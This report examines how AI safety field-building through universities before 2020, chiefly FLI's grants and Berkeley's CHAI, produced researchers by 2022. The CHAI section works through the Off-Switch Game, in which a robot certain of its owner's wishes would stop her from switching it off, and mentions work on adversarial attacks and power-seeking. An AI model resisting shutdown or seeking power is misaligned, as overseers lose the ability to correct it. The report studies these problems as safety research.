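# University Training of AI Safety Researchers Before 2020: What It Produced and Whether More Money Could Have Trained a Larger Cohort by 2022

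## Why did funders turn to universities, and what did a PhD pipeline require?

AI safety research, in the narrow sense, is technical work whose main purpose is to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Many people use the phrase more broadly for any work on the robustness, interpretability, fairness or reliability of AI systems, whatever the motive. Counts of researchers in this report use the narrow sense unless otherwise noted.

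Between 2015 and 2020, a few funders tried to establish AI safety research in universities. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit in Boston, ran a grants competition in 2015, funded mainly by Elon Musk. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) there in 2016. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving and the largest early funder of AI safety in academia, backed CHAI's launch and later started a fellowship for PhD students. All of them needed a pipeline that took interested students through a supervised doctorate and into research work. Whether more money could have produced many more researchers by the end of 2022 depends heavily on how long each stage takes.

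### The field in 2014–2016

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017) estimates that two organisations did almost all the AI safety work of 2014 and spent $1.75 million between them. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford mostly studied long-run strategy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, did mathematical research with little emphasis on deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI. Spending on AI safety roughly doubled to $3.3 million in 2015 and doubled again to $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had some explicit AI safety program.

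Very few people worked on AI safety at the end of 2016. MIRI had seven research fellows, Google DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers (most of them brand new), and OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps 0.5 to 1.5. These numbers are rough, and the industry spending estimates are based on conversations and a flat guess of $300,000 per researcher. The totals exclude people who worked on verification or transparency for other reasons, which fits the narrow sense of AI safety, but they include strategy and outreach, so the amount of technical safety research was even smaller.

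Almost no professors worked mainly on AI safety. In explaining its grant to CHAI, Open Philanthropy (2016) wrote that Russell appeared more focused on the risks from AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. A funder has some reason to praise its grantee, but Open Philanthropy's staff had spent that spring talking to AI researchers and would probably have noticed another senior academic with the same focus.

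In 2015, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a short survey of the cause, listed five small institutes, three of them too new to have a budget figure. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that very little of the attention to the problem came from people with substantial expertise in machine learning. The questions they left for later included whether a philanthropist could help by supporting PhD, postdoctoral or fellowship programs, and in what form.

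### The case for universities

Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, made AI a priority for the organisation in May 2016, partly because he saw at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years (Karnofsky 2016, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). He defined this as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI would qualify, for example, if it could perform, at a cost similar to human labour, the tasks that made up the majority of the world's full-time jobs in 2016.

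He held the 10% figure with moderate confidence and was highly confident only of 1%. Expert surveys played a small part in his estimate. The one he thought most useful, from 2014, implied a 10% chance of machines able to do most human jobs by 2024 (the median) or 2034 (the mean), but he suspected that the respondents had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with three AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. All three were his friends and early in their careers, and he acknowledged that they did not represent the field.

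Karnofsky's companion essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, discussed what a funder could do. The few organisations working on the risks mostly had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and few of their staff were experienced machine-learning researchers. Academic culture gave those researchers little incentive to study the risks. Karnofsky wanted leading scientists to play leading roles. His list of things to fund included academic centers, workshops, requests for proposals and, under the label "pipeline building", fellowships for people who would know both the technology and its risks. He thought a larger group of such people would be worth having even if their early research proved useless.

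He also worried that if funders bypassed the universities and promoted particular lines of research without the support of leading AI researchers, the whole field might take the subject less seriously. To learn what researchers thought, Open Philanthropy had asked 35 researchers and students to talk, and 25 did. Most had given the risks little thought, and few were hostile. This is mildly encouraging at best, because several prominent people whom the staff expected to be sceptical declined to talk.

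A year later, Daniel Dewey, the program officer for the area, made a more practical version of the argument in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017), a talk to an effective altruism audience. He said that academic AI and machine learning already had people with the skills needed for alignment research, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. The task was to interest these researchers in a new problem. He contrasted this with AI strategy and policy, where Open Philanthropy could find no natural academic home and did not really know how to build a field.

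The field had a "chickens and eggs" problem. A research field needs professors who can host students, students who want to work on the subject, and workshops where both can find out which questions matter. A student cannot easily choose a subject that no professor will supervise, a professor has little reason to move into a subject that no student asks about, and workshops need professors and students to organise them. A funder could solve this by paying for all three at once. Paying for only one may achieve little, because there could be too few supervisors for the students on fellowships, or no students who care about a new professor's topic.

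Dewey thought academic field building was "among the best ways" to prepare experts even if advanced AI arrived soon, despite the time it takes to train PhD students. He shared Karnofsky's view that it might, with a better than 10% chance by 2036. He argued that the students Open Philanthropy was finding already had many of the necessary skills, so it could get them thinking about safety right away. This is a case for redirecting students who are already in the pipeline, where the benefit starts well before anyone graduates. It is a much weaker case for recruiting undergraduates into new PhD places. Dewey gave no figures for how many redirected students would stay in the subject, and he did not compare the cost with that of hiring researchers at a nonprofit or a company.

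He also acknowledged that some researchers had told him the alignment problem would more or less solve itself on the way to useful AI. If they were right, he reasoned, the world would have an academic field it did not strictly need, which seemed acceptable to him. He also liked field growth because funders could measure it, whereas nobody can rerun the long-term future to see which grants helped. That is a fair reason, but a count of researchers measures whether a program recruited people and is a poor guide to whether they made AI safer.

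The history of other fields offered some support for funding universities. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2017) examined how earlier donors had built up young fields and concluded that the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and centers, often work. The quickest success he described was in bioethics, where the Kennedy Foundation paid to create an institute at Georgetown University in 1971. Within three years, the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. American geriatrics took far longer. The John A. Hartford Foundation began to concentrate on it in the early 1980s and had made 560 grants worth $451 million by 2012.

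Muehlhauser also described two young fields, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, whose advocates courted the public before they had done much science and disparaged researchers in neighboring disciplines. The feuds that followed plausibly stunted both fields. An AI safety community made up largely of outsiders had reason to avoid the same mistakes.

These histories should not carry too much weight. Muehlhauser drew many of his candidates from collections of philanthropic successes, and he examined most of them only briefly, apart from bioethics. The Kennedy figures are encouraging about speed, but they count students who had enrolled, and bioethics could draw on trained theologians and philosophers who were ready to switch.

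### How a machine-learning PhD works

In the United States, students usually apply to computer science PhD programs in December to start the following autumn. A committee of professors reads the applications, and in machine learning an applicant's chances depend a good deal on whether a professor wants to supervise them. Some departments match each student with a supervisor at admission, while others give students about a year to find one. Students combine courses with research for the first two years, then do almost nothing but research.

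Students rarely pay for a computer science PhD themselves. Of the people who received US computer science doctorates in 2022, 88% had their tuition waived in whole or part, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. Money for living costs comes from one of three sources: a professor can employ the student as a research assistant on a grant, the department can employ them as a teaching assistant, or an outside body can award a fellowship directly to the student, covering a stipend and tuition.

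A student's source of funding affects what they work on. A research assistant has to spend much of the week on whatever the professor promised the granting agency. A fellowship gives the student more freedom to choose a topic, but they still need a supervisor who will accept it and can judge the work. In 2017, Dewey noted that Open Philanthropy still supported students mainly through their professors' grants and was only planning a fellowship. Private funders can also support students who are ineligible for some public funding. About 60% of the 2022 computer science graduates held temporary visas, and the US government's best-known graduate fellowship, the National Science Foundation's, is open only to citizens, nationals and permanent residents.

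The median computer science PhD graduate in 2022 took 5.8 years from the start of the doctoral program and 6.9 years from the start of graduate school, including any earlier master's study. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics gives medians of 5.7 and 6.8 years for 2024. These medians slightly understate the time to plan for, partly because they cover only people who finished. The field is also growing, with US computer science doctorates rising from 1,484 in 2022 to 1,772 in 2024, and the fast finishers in large recent classes graduate first, which lowers the median.

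A British PhD is shorter. Students typically arrive with a master's degree or a strong four-year first degree, apply to a particular supervisor or an advertised project, and start research almost immediately. Funding normally lasts three to four years and often comes from a government research council through the university. Since 2014, many AI students have instead joined Centres for Doctoral Training, which admit a class each year to a four-year program.

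At the US median of 5.8 years, a PhD student who starts in September finishes in the early summer of the sixth year. Autumn 2016 was therefore the last US entry date from which a typical student would graduate by the end of 2022. Those students had applied around December 2015, five months before Karnofsky announced his priority, and they already had their places by 29 August 2016, the date the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) gives for the news of its founding grant. A funder that moved in 2016 would have had to rely mainly on students who were already enrolled, or on unusually quick ones, to produce new US graduates by 2022.

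### Hiring professors, and what an endowed chair is

Universities hire professors on a yearly cycle. A US computer science department first needs its university's permission to fill a post. It advertises in the autumn, interviews a shortlist between about January and April, and makes offers in the spring. The new professor arrives that autumn at the earliest, and often a year later, after a postdoctoral position or a spell in industry. Most start as assistant professors, and after about six years a tenure decision makes the job permanent or ends it. Until then they need publications that senior people in the field respect, so working on an unfashionable subject is risky.

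An endowed chair is a professorship funded by the yearly payout from a permanently invested gift. If the university pays out 4.5% a year, for example, a $4 million gift yields $180,000 annually for salary or research. The donor can usually specify the chair's field, while the university chooses the person. A chair does not necessarily add anybody to the faculty, because universities often award one to a professor they already employ, as an honour and a source of flexible money. To get an additional professor, the donor has to negotiate for a new post and then wait for the department to find someone good enough to fill it.

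### What a funder can buy by a given date

People who argue about whether universities could have "trained more people" by 2022 tend to conflate three results that take very different amounts of time to produce.

| Result | What has to happen first | Latest start for a result by the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| A student doing safety research | An enrolled student changes topic, or a new student enters and finds a willing supervisor | About 2021 for an enrolled student; an application in December 2020 for a new US student |
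| A graduate | A whole PhD, or the rest of one for a student who switches | Entry in autumn 2016 (US median) or autumn 2018 (UK, four years); later for a student part-way through |
| A professor who trains others | A faculty search, the professor's arrival, then the admission of students | A search in autumn 2020 for a first student; in autumn 2015 for a first US graduate |

The dates hold only if the first search succeeds, the professor arrives the next autumn and takes students at once, and new US students begin serious research after a year. A qualified candidate for the professorship must also exist. If the funder has to train that person too, the wait roughly doubles. A student who entered a US program in 2016 and went straight into a faculty job in 2022 might admit a first student in 2023 and see that student graduate in 2029. That is a reasonable investment for someone planning towards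 2036, as Karnofsky and Dewey were, but by 2022 it would have produced only one new professor, with no students yet.

To judge whether any program could have made a large difference, this report defines a sizeable cohort as at least 100 additional safety researchers active by the end of 2022. No funder set that target. An additional researcher is someone who works on AI safety, in the narrow sense, and would not have done so without the funding. Since a doctoral student can be an active researcher, an estimate must also state how many of the 100 are still students.

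A hundred people is about eight times the dozen or so researchers AI Impacts counted at MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain at the end of 2016, but only about 7% of the number of computer science doctorates US universities awarded in 2022.

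## What did the Future of Life Institute's research grants produce?

FLI's grants were the first formal attempt to pay mainstream academics to work on AI safety. In January 2015, FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter in which many leading AI researchers called for work on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk then pledged $10 million for such work, and within the month FLI invited proposals for the first $6 million.

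### The 2015 competition

The call for proposals in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* offered projects roughly $100,000 to $500,000 over up to three years, with more possible for a new policy center. FLI expected to spend about half the money on computer science and the rest on policy, law, ethics, economics and education. It gave priority to research that would still matter if AI greatly surpassed its abilities at the time. Near-term problems also qualified if solving them was likely to be an important first step, a test that much ordinary AI research could meet.

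In *AI grant results*, FLI's president, Max Tegmark (2015), reported about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million. FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter of applicants to submit full proposals by 17 May. A panel met in late June, and FLI named 37 winners on 1 July. About one applicant in eight succeeded, and the winners shared about 7% of the money requested.

The good safety research waiting for a funder amounted to less than the $100 million. Three-quarters of the applicants were rejected at the first stage, and Open Philanthropy staff who read first-round proposals found noticeably fewer very strong ones than FLI's poll of the reviewers had indicated.

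Musk capped his contribution at $6 million, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had to spread it evenly over three years. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so that FLI could fund all the proposals the panel thought strongest. The two contributions total about $7.2 million, consistent with the "about $7 million" in FLI's July announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

FLI's program page now lists a total of $6.5 million for 37 researchers, while FLI's index of its grant programs lists 34 grants. FLI explains neither figure. The count of 34 probably comes from incomplete records. The program page describes 34 projects but omits Francesca Rossi's, even though it includes two of her papers among the results. The $6.5 million may be what FLI eventually paid, since the $7 million was the planned total and FLI paid most multi-year grants one year at a time, but that is a guess.

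The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a policy research center run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Four conference and education grants totaled another $449,000. The remaining $5.2 million or so funded 32 research projects, at an average of about $164,000 each. These ranged from Stuart Russell's work on machines that learn what people want to studies of liability law and the effect of trading algorithms on financial markets. Only about nine of the 34 project summaries, by a rough count, describe technical work aimed mainly at advanced AI. Most of the other computer science projects, such as one on robots that explain their decisions, are AI safety only in the broad sense.

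### Papers and workshops

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) credits the grantees with 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that they organised or took part in. The *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018) lists another 33 academic papers and 118 conferences and workshops for 2017.

These numbers overstate what the grants caused. The Future of Life Institute's program page lists 43 publications, presumably the same ones, and at least six of them are technical reports, working papers or preprints. One publication dates from 2013, and at least four others appeared at the February 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The submission deadline for that conference was in September 2015, just as most of the grants were starting, so the researchers must have done most of that work before the grants began.

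Some of the papers became part of the AI safety literature. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, examined how to stop a system from learning to avoid being switched off. Russell's group at Berkeley published a formal model of a machine that helps a person while still learning what the person wants.

The events probably brought more people into AI safety than the papers did. One grant supported a workshop on reliable machine learning at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute ran a 22-day colloquium series that drew more than 50 people from 25 institutions. They included David Krueger and Tom Everitt, graduate students at Montreal and the Australian National University who went on to careers in AI safety. But students who travel to a safety event are usually already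 interested in the subject, so it would be wrong to credit the series with their careers. At Berkeley, Russell and two colleagues taught a graduate course on "Human-Compatible AI" in spring 2016.

### Open Philanthropy's review

The most useful assessment of the first round is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), which its staff wrote about a year and a half after the projects began. They were judging their own grant, and FLI staff read the text before publication, but their verdict was fairly restrained.

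Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they probably would not have happened without the competition. Eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway. Some of the six policy and strategy projects might have gone ahead regardless, and Open Philanthropy doubted it would have wanted to fund any of them directly. Open Philanthropy's staff had low confidence in these judgments because they had not evaluated the projects in depth. They did not name most of the projects, so outsiders cannot check the ratings.

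The review examined what Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 had paid for. About eight of the winning projects had been below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. It is unclear whether all eight depended on Open Philanthropy's money, because FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other grants.

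Open Philanthropy also influenced the selection. Dario Amodei, one of its scientific advisers, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals that seemed unlikely to reach the second round without him. Ten advanced and four won grants. Howie Lempel, who managed the relationship with FLI, thought the results justified the money but was less sure they justified his time. Since the competition would have gone ahead anyway, Open Philanthropy's staff believed their grant had added relatively little to the total number of papers and workshops.

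The competition may have done more good by influencing government funders. Government agencies spend far more on AI research than FLI could, so even a small change in their priorities might matter more than 37 grants. A National Science Foundation program director contacted Russell partly because of FLI's open letter, and after Russell argued for it, the foundation included language similar to FLI's in one of its calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy also suspected a link between the competition and a US military research program on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence. Open Philanthropy's staff could not tell how much of this the competition itself had caused.

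### Budgets smaller than the cost of a student

Many of the projects ran for three years on an average of around $60,000 a year. This surprised Open Philanthropy's staff, who would have expected one graduate student to cost more.

The competition pushed budgets down. According to Open Philanthropy, FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to win, and the average grant was deliberately lowered to fund more projects. FLI also capped university overhead, the charge for buildings and administration, at 15%, which left more of each grant for research. Some applicants were unsure whether or when they had to negotiate the cap with their universities.

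An FLI grant lasted three years at most, about half the length of a US PhD, and the yearly instalments made it harder for grantees to plan hires and get university approval for them. It could pay for part of an existing student's time, or for travel and a workshop, but it was a poor basis for admitting a new student. Outside universities, AI Impacts used $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute to pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left for workshops and a website (Grace 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*).

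Larger grants would have helped individual professors, but the whole fund was small compared with the cost of doctoral training. If FLI had spent all $7.2 million on PhD students, at $60,000 a year for the US median of 5.8 years, each doctorate would have cost $348,000 and the fund would have covered about 20. The number would have been lower in practice, because Open Philanthropy thought $60,000 was too little for a student. FLI began funding PhD students directly in 2022, when it awarded its first fellowships.

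The small grants may also have affected who took part. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were considering withdrawing because the application was long and the likely grant small. They stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy never learned why, but thought the withdrawals might partly explain why deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. If small grants led deep learning researchers to withdraw, the competition lost some of the people best placed to train students in the methods that soon dominated AI.

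### Old research under a new label

By April 2017, Open Philanthropy's staff had become more worried about proposals that were labeled as AI safety research but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. The staff gave no examples and did not estimate how common such proposals were.

The call for proposals welcomed near-term problems, and a professor with an established research program could truthfully describe much of it as making AI more reliable. A grant of $60,000 a year also gave such a professor little reason to start something new.

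Stefano Ermon's project at Stanford shows how hard it is to judge individual grants. Four of the 43 listed publications came from his group, all on mathematical techniques for probabilistic reasoning. Ermon argued in his proposal that autonomous systems would be safer if such techniques had guaranteed accuracy, which is plausible. But he had published closely related work since 2013, and the four papers would have suited a grant that never mentioned safety equally well. FLI may have enabled him to do more of this research without turning anyone into a safety researcher in the narrow sense.

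A relabelled project can still be useful if it makes the subject respectable. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University had a grant to study how AI systems can cope with situations their designers never anticipated. He was also president of the AAAI, and he devoted his presidential address in February 2016 to making AI robust. The address put the subject in front of researchers and students whom a small nonprofit would have struggled to reach. A speaker on the Future of Life Institute's podcast later claimed that the grants had made an "enormous impact" because the field had been so short of money and talent, though FLI was praising its own program.

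### The second round

In July 2018, FLI awarded another $2 million of Musk's money, half of what it had held back in 2015. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists ten grants. This round focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across a wide range of tasks, so it fit a narrow definition of AI safety better than the earlier grants did.

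| Lead investigator | Institution | Subject | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Yale | Governance of advanced AI | $276,000 |
| Marcus Hutter | Australian National University | Control of a superintelligent system, studied mathematically | $276,000 |
| Dorsa Sadigh | Stanford | Learning people's preferences for safe interaction with robots | $250,000 |
| Owain Evans | Oxford | Dividing reasoning into small tasks to help people oversee stronger AI | $225,000 |
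| The Anh Han | Teesside | Incentives to keep safety agreements in an AI race | $224,747 |
| José Hernández-Orallo | Cambridge | The generality of AI systems and its risks | $220,000 |
| Peter Stone | Texas | Teaching robots through moral feedback | $200,000 |
| Josh Tenenbaum | MIT | How people cooperate with unfamiliar partners | $150,000 |
| Stefano Ermon | Stanford | Inferring the goals of several interacting agents | $100,000 |
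| James Miller | Smith College | A guide to utility functions for AGI theorists | $78,289 |

The 2018 grants averaged $200,000. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* allowed projects of up to three years, so an average grant spread over the full three years again provided about $67,000 a year. The results are harder to trace than those of the first round because the institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* describes the ten projects but lists no papers, events or students.

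### Did the grantees train safety researchers?

FLI's program page and Open Philanthropy's review give the number of papers and workshops, but not the number of students the first round supported. The later careers of a few grantees give some indication of what the grants produced. Russell, the best-known of them, later founded CHAI with much larger grants.

The best evidence of students moving towards safety comes from Percy Liang's students at Stanford. Liang's 2015 project dealt with machine-learning systems that fail when conditions change. His PhD student Jacob Steinhardt wrote a paper with him on estimating such failures and later became a professor at Berkeley, where he has supervised safety research. But Steinhardt did not need FLI's money to become interested in safety, since he had led one of the education proposals in 2015. Aditi Raghunathan is a better candidate for a researcher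 the grant brought into the field. Open Philanthropy described her in 2018 as a second-year student of Liang's working on provably reliable machine learning, so she started her PhD after the grant began. It is not known whether the grant paid for any of her work or influenced her choice of subject.

Owain Evans stayed in AI safety. In 2016 he wrote papers with Krueger, Jan Leike and others, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, and he later founded Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group. But he worked at a research institute, and in those years his influence came more through collaborators than through a large group of PhD students.

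Ermon used his second grant to study how machines could infer goals from behaviour, which brought his research closer to alignment. He has since co-founded Inception, a company that builds language models. Rossi held a chair at the University of Padua when she applied, but by June 2016 she was at IBM Research, where she later led work on AI ethics. A professor who moves to a company can still do safety research but usually trains far fewer PhD students.

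A generous estimate is that the first round added 13 researchers who were still active at the end of 2022, one for each of the 13 projects that Open Philanthropy rated most highly. The real number was probably smaller, given the projects' budgets and the likelihood that some had no students. The 2018 round could have added a few more. This estimate leaves out people who entered the field because the grants made it more respectable, a benefit that Open Philanthropy believed in but could not measure.

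## What did the Center for Human-Compatible AI produce?

Unlike FLI's many small grants, CHAI's launch grant of just under $5.6 million went to one group of professors and lasted long enough to cover most of a doctorate. CHAI is the closest thing from the period to a test of what a funder could get from a university by 2022.

### Funding

In August 2016, Open Philanthropy awarded the center a launch grant of $5,555,550 over five years. Russell's seven partners were already professors, three at Berkeley and two each at Cornell and Michigan. The grant gave them money for students and staff but added no faculty.

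Russell estimated that with full funding the center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grant averaged $1.1 million a year. He also had roughly $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Most of that money already had a use. He had applied to the National Science Foundation for another $7 million to $10 million, but the competition was stiff, and Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else likely to give the center a substantial sum soon.

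Open Philanthropy's staff forecast a 50% chance that, in two years, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of their technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation in the field. It is unclear whether this came true, because Open Philanthropy has not added the result to its page on the grant, and the grant amounts do not show what CHAI spent in 2018. CHAI probably met the reputation condition, since its researchers were by then publishing at the main machine-learning conferences. The spending condition is more doubtful, because other donors would have had to provide around $900,000 a year, and the grants Russell already had in 2016 fell well short of that.

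Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records a November 2019 supplement to CHAI of $200,000 over two years, which Open Philanthropy intended for research by graduate students and postdocs. Good Ventures is the foundation that pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, also from Good Ventures, dates a much larger grant to January 2021, when Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years so that CHAI could expand its research and train more students. This came to about $2.4 million a year, more than double the earlier rate but only about a third of the $7 million a year that Russell had thought he could use.

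The $11,955,246 includes a revision from April 2024. The original amount was probably $11.3 million to $11.4 million, because *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, puts Open Philanthropy's total at just over $17.1 million by June 2022. CHAI depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, since the same entry lists about $900,000 in total from two other funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Effective Altruism Funds.

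Open Philanthropy also supported CHAI indirectly, through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that hires people and buys equipment for university groups. It gave BERI $250,000 for research engineers after professors and students suggested that CHAI could make more progress with engineering help. Later grants to BERI included $705,000 over two years for researchers and general support, $1,126,160 for a computing cluster and $500,000 for interns. These four grants total almost $2.6 million.

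### Assistance games

CHAI's main line of research starts from an objection to how engineers usually build AI systems. Under this approach, which Russell (2020) calls the "standard model" in *Progress Report*, a designer gives the machine a fixed objective to pursue. If the objective leaves something out, a more capable machine can do more damage. Social media companies, for example, have built systems to maximise "engagement" by choosing what people read, with side effects that few people wanted.

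Russell's alternative is to make the machine uncertain about the objective. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a single payoff, which depends on the person's preferences. The machine does not know these preferences. It starts with a prior, a probability for each thing the person might want, and revises it as it observes what the person does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a PhD student at Berkeley, published the first version with Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan in 2016. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, after an existing method for inferring goals from behaviour.

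The same four researchers showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) why such a machine might let a person turn it off. Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a box of old papers. It assigns a 60% probability to the owner wanting the box gone, in which case throwing it out is worth 10 points to her. It assigns a 40% probability to her treasuring the papers, in which case throwing them out costs her 10 points. Switching off leaves the box where it is and is worth 0. The robot can do one of three things:

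- It can throw the box out at once, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- It can switch itself off, for a value of 0.
- It can announce its plan and wait, with the off switch in the owner's reach. If she wants the box gone she lets it continue, and if she treasures the papers she turns it off. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by waiting. It leaves the switch alone only because the owner knows something it does not, and her decision to press the switch is good evidence that the plan was bad. In general, if *U* is the plan's value to the owner, waiting is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never less than the value of acting at once or of switching off.

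That result assumes that the owner never makes a mistake. Suppose instead she chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whatever she prefers. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting at once only if *e* is below 40%. If the robot were 95% sure that she wanted the box gone, it would wait only if she erred less than 5% of the time. With these symmetrical payoffs, the robot defers to her as long as she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

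The safety guarantee fails when the robot is certain of what its owner wants. A robot that is certain she wants the box gone expects 10 points from acting and sees nothing to learn from her. If she reaches for the switch, the robot can only conclude that she is making a mistake, and it expects to gain by stopping her, even if she actually treasures the papers. Russell concedes that a machine with a badly chosen prior can wrongly become certain that it knows what people want, and so still resist shutdown. He claims only that the paper solves part of the problem. That seems fair, although designers still have the hard task of choosing a prior that never rules out the truth.

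Other papers extended the idea. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the goal a designer writes down as evidence of what the designer wanted, reliable mainly in the situations the designer had in mind. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) builds on the observation that people have already arranged the world partly to suit themselves, so a machine can learn something about their preferences from a single look at it. Several later studies involved real people, whose behaviour was more complicated than the simple models allowed.

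CHAI's researchers also attacked existing systems. Adam Gleave, a PhD student, and his colleagues showed in 2020 that agents that seemed robust in simulated contests could lose to an opponent trained to exploit them. Some of the same group later beat superhuman Go programs, using what Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, describes as a silly strategy that no human would fall for.

CHAI's researchers published 54 papers in the 18 months to December 2021, according to the *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022). The list is a poor measure of AI safety research in the narrow sense because it covers other topics too. It includes *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a theoretical argument that many different goals give a system reason to gain power, but also a study of cause and effect on online platforms and a test of language models' general knowledge. Many of the papers are by affiliates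 whose salaries and students CHAI did not fund.

### Students, courses and workshops

By September 2020, CHAI had, by Russell's count, 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 30 graduate students and postdocs, and a staff of five. About 25 of the 30 were PhD students. A record six new PhD students arrived that autumn to study with him and Dragan. The admissions committee of Berkeley's AI lab had noticed more applicants mentioning CHAI in their statements, which suggests that the center was attracting students as well as funding them. Russell's 2022 report repeats the headcount word for word, so it isn't evidence of a new count.

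CHAI's professors taught two more graduate courses after the one on human-compatible AI in spring 2016. Russell and Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked at MIRI, taught one on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence in 2018. In 2020 Russell, two philosophers and an economist taught one on how a machine should act for many people whose preferences conflict. CHAI also ran weekly seminars and took interns, whom the PhD students helped select and supervise. The students valued the informal parts of their training more, particularly the help they gave one another and the daily contact with the rest of Berkeley's AI lab.

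The annual workshop grew from 30 people in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when it moved online because of the pandemic. Just over half of the 2020 attendees told CHAI that they had made significant changes to their work as a result. That is a high proportion, but past participants recommend most of the guests, so the audience was unusually receptive.

CHAI also reached readers who don't appear in a count of its graduates. The *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest that Rohin Shah started during his PhD, probably had the widest reach of any student project. By 2020 it had more than 1,700 subscribers, and Shah's team of 12 had summarised almost 1,500 papers. Russell published *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers, in 2019, and added the ideas behind assistance games to the 2020 edition of his textbook, which almost 1,500 universities use.

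### Who finished by the end of 2022

Nine PhD students whom CHAI claims as alumni had clearly finished their PhDs by the end of 2022. Their dates and current positions come mainly from CHAI's *Our People* as of September 2026, and their first jobs mainly from Russell's progress reports.

| Student | Started | Finished | First job | Position listed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At Berkeley before CHAI** | | | | |
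| Dorsa Sadigh | 2012 | 2017 | Assistant professor, Stanford | Assistant professor, Stanford |
| Jaime Fisac | 2013 | 2018 or 2019 | Research scientist, Waymo | Assistant professor, Princeton |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013 | 2020 or 2021 | Assistant professor, MIT, after a planned year at Facebook | Assistant professor, MIT |
| Rohin Shah | 2014 | 2020 | Research scientist, DeepMind | Research scientist, Google DeepMind |
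| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2015 | 2021 | Postdoc, Cornell Tech | Chief executive, Hortus AI |
| **Applied before CHAI, arrived in 2016** | | | | |
| Thanard Kurutach | 2016 | 2020 or 2021 | Research scientist, Cruise | Research scientist, Cruise |
| Vael Gates | 2016 | 2021 | Postdoc, Stanford | Head of community, FAR AI |
| **Applied after CHAI's launch** | | | | |
| Smitha Milli | 2017 | 2022 | Postdoc | Research scientist, Meta |
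| Dan Hendrycks | 2018 | 2022 | Director, Center for AI Safety | Director, Center for AI Safety |

The last column may be out of date for alumni who have since changed jobs or been promoted. CHAI updates its list irregularly, and one professor's entry still lists a move planned for July 2018. The table gives two finishing years where CHAI's own documents conflict. Russell also reported six students finishing between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, but one of them, Karthika Mohan, was a postdoc who left to become a professor at Oregon State University.

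The total could be 11. Russell named four more graduates for the year from May 2022: Adam Gleave, Michael Dennis, Paria Rashidinejad and Andrea Bajcsy. CHAI dates Gleave's and Dennis's doctorates to 2023, but Rashidinejad and Bajcsy may have finished before the end of 2022.

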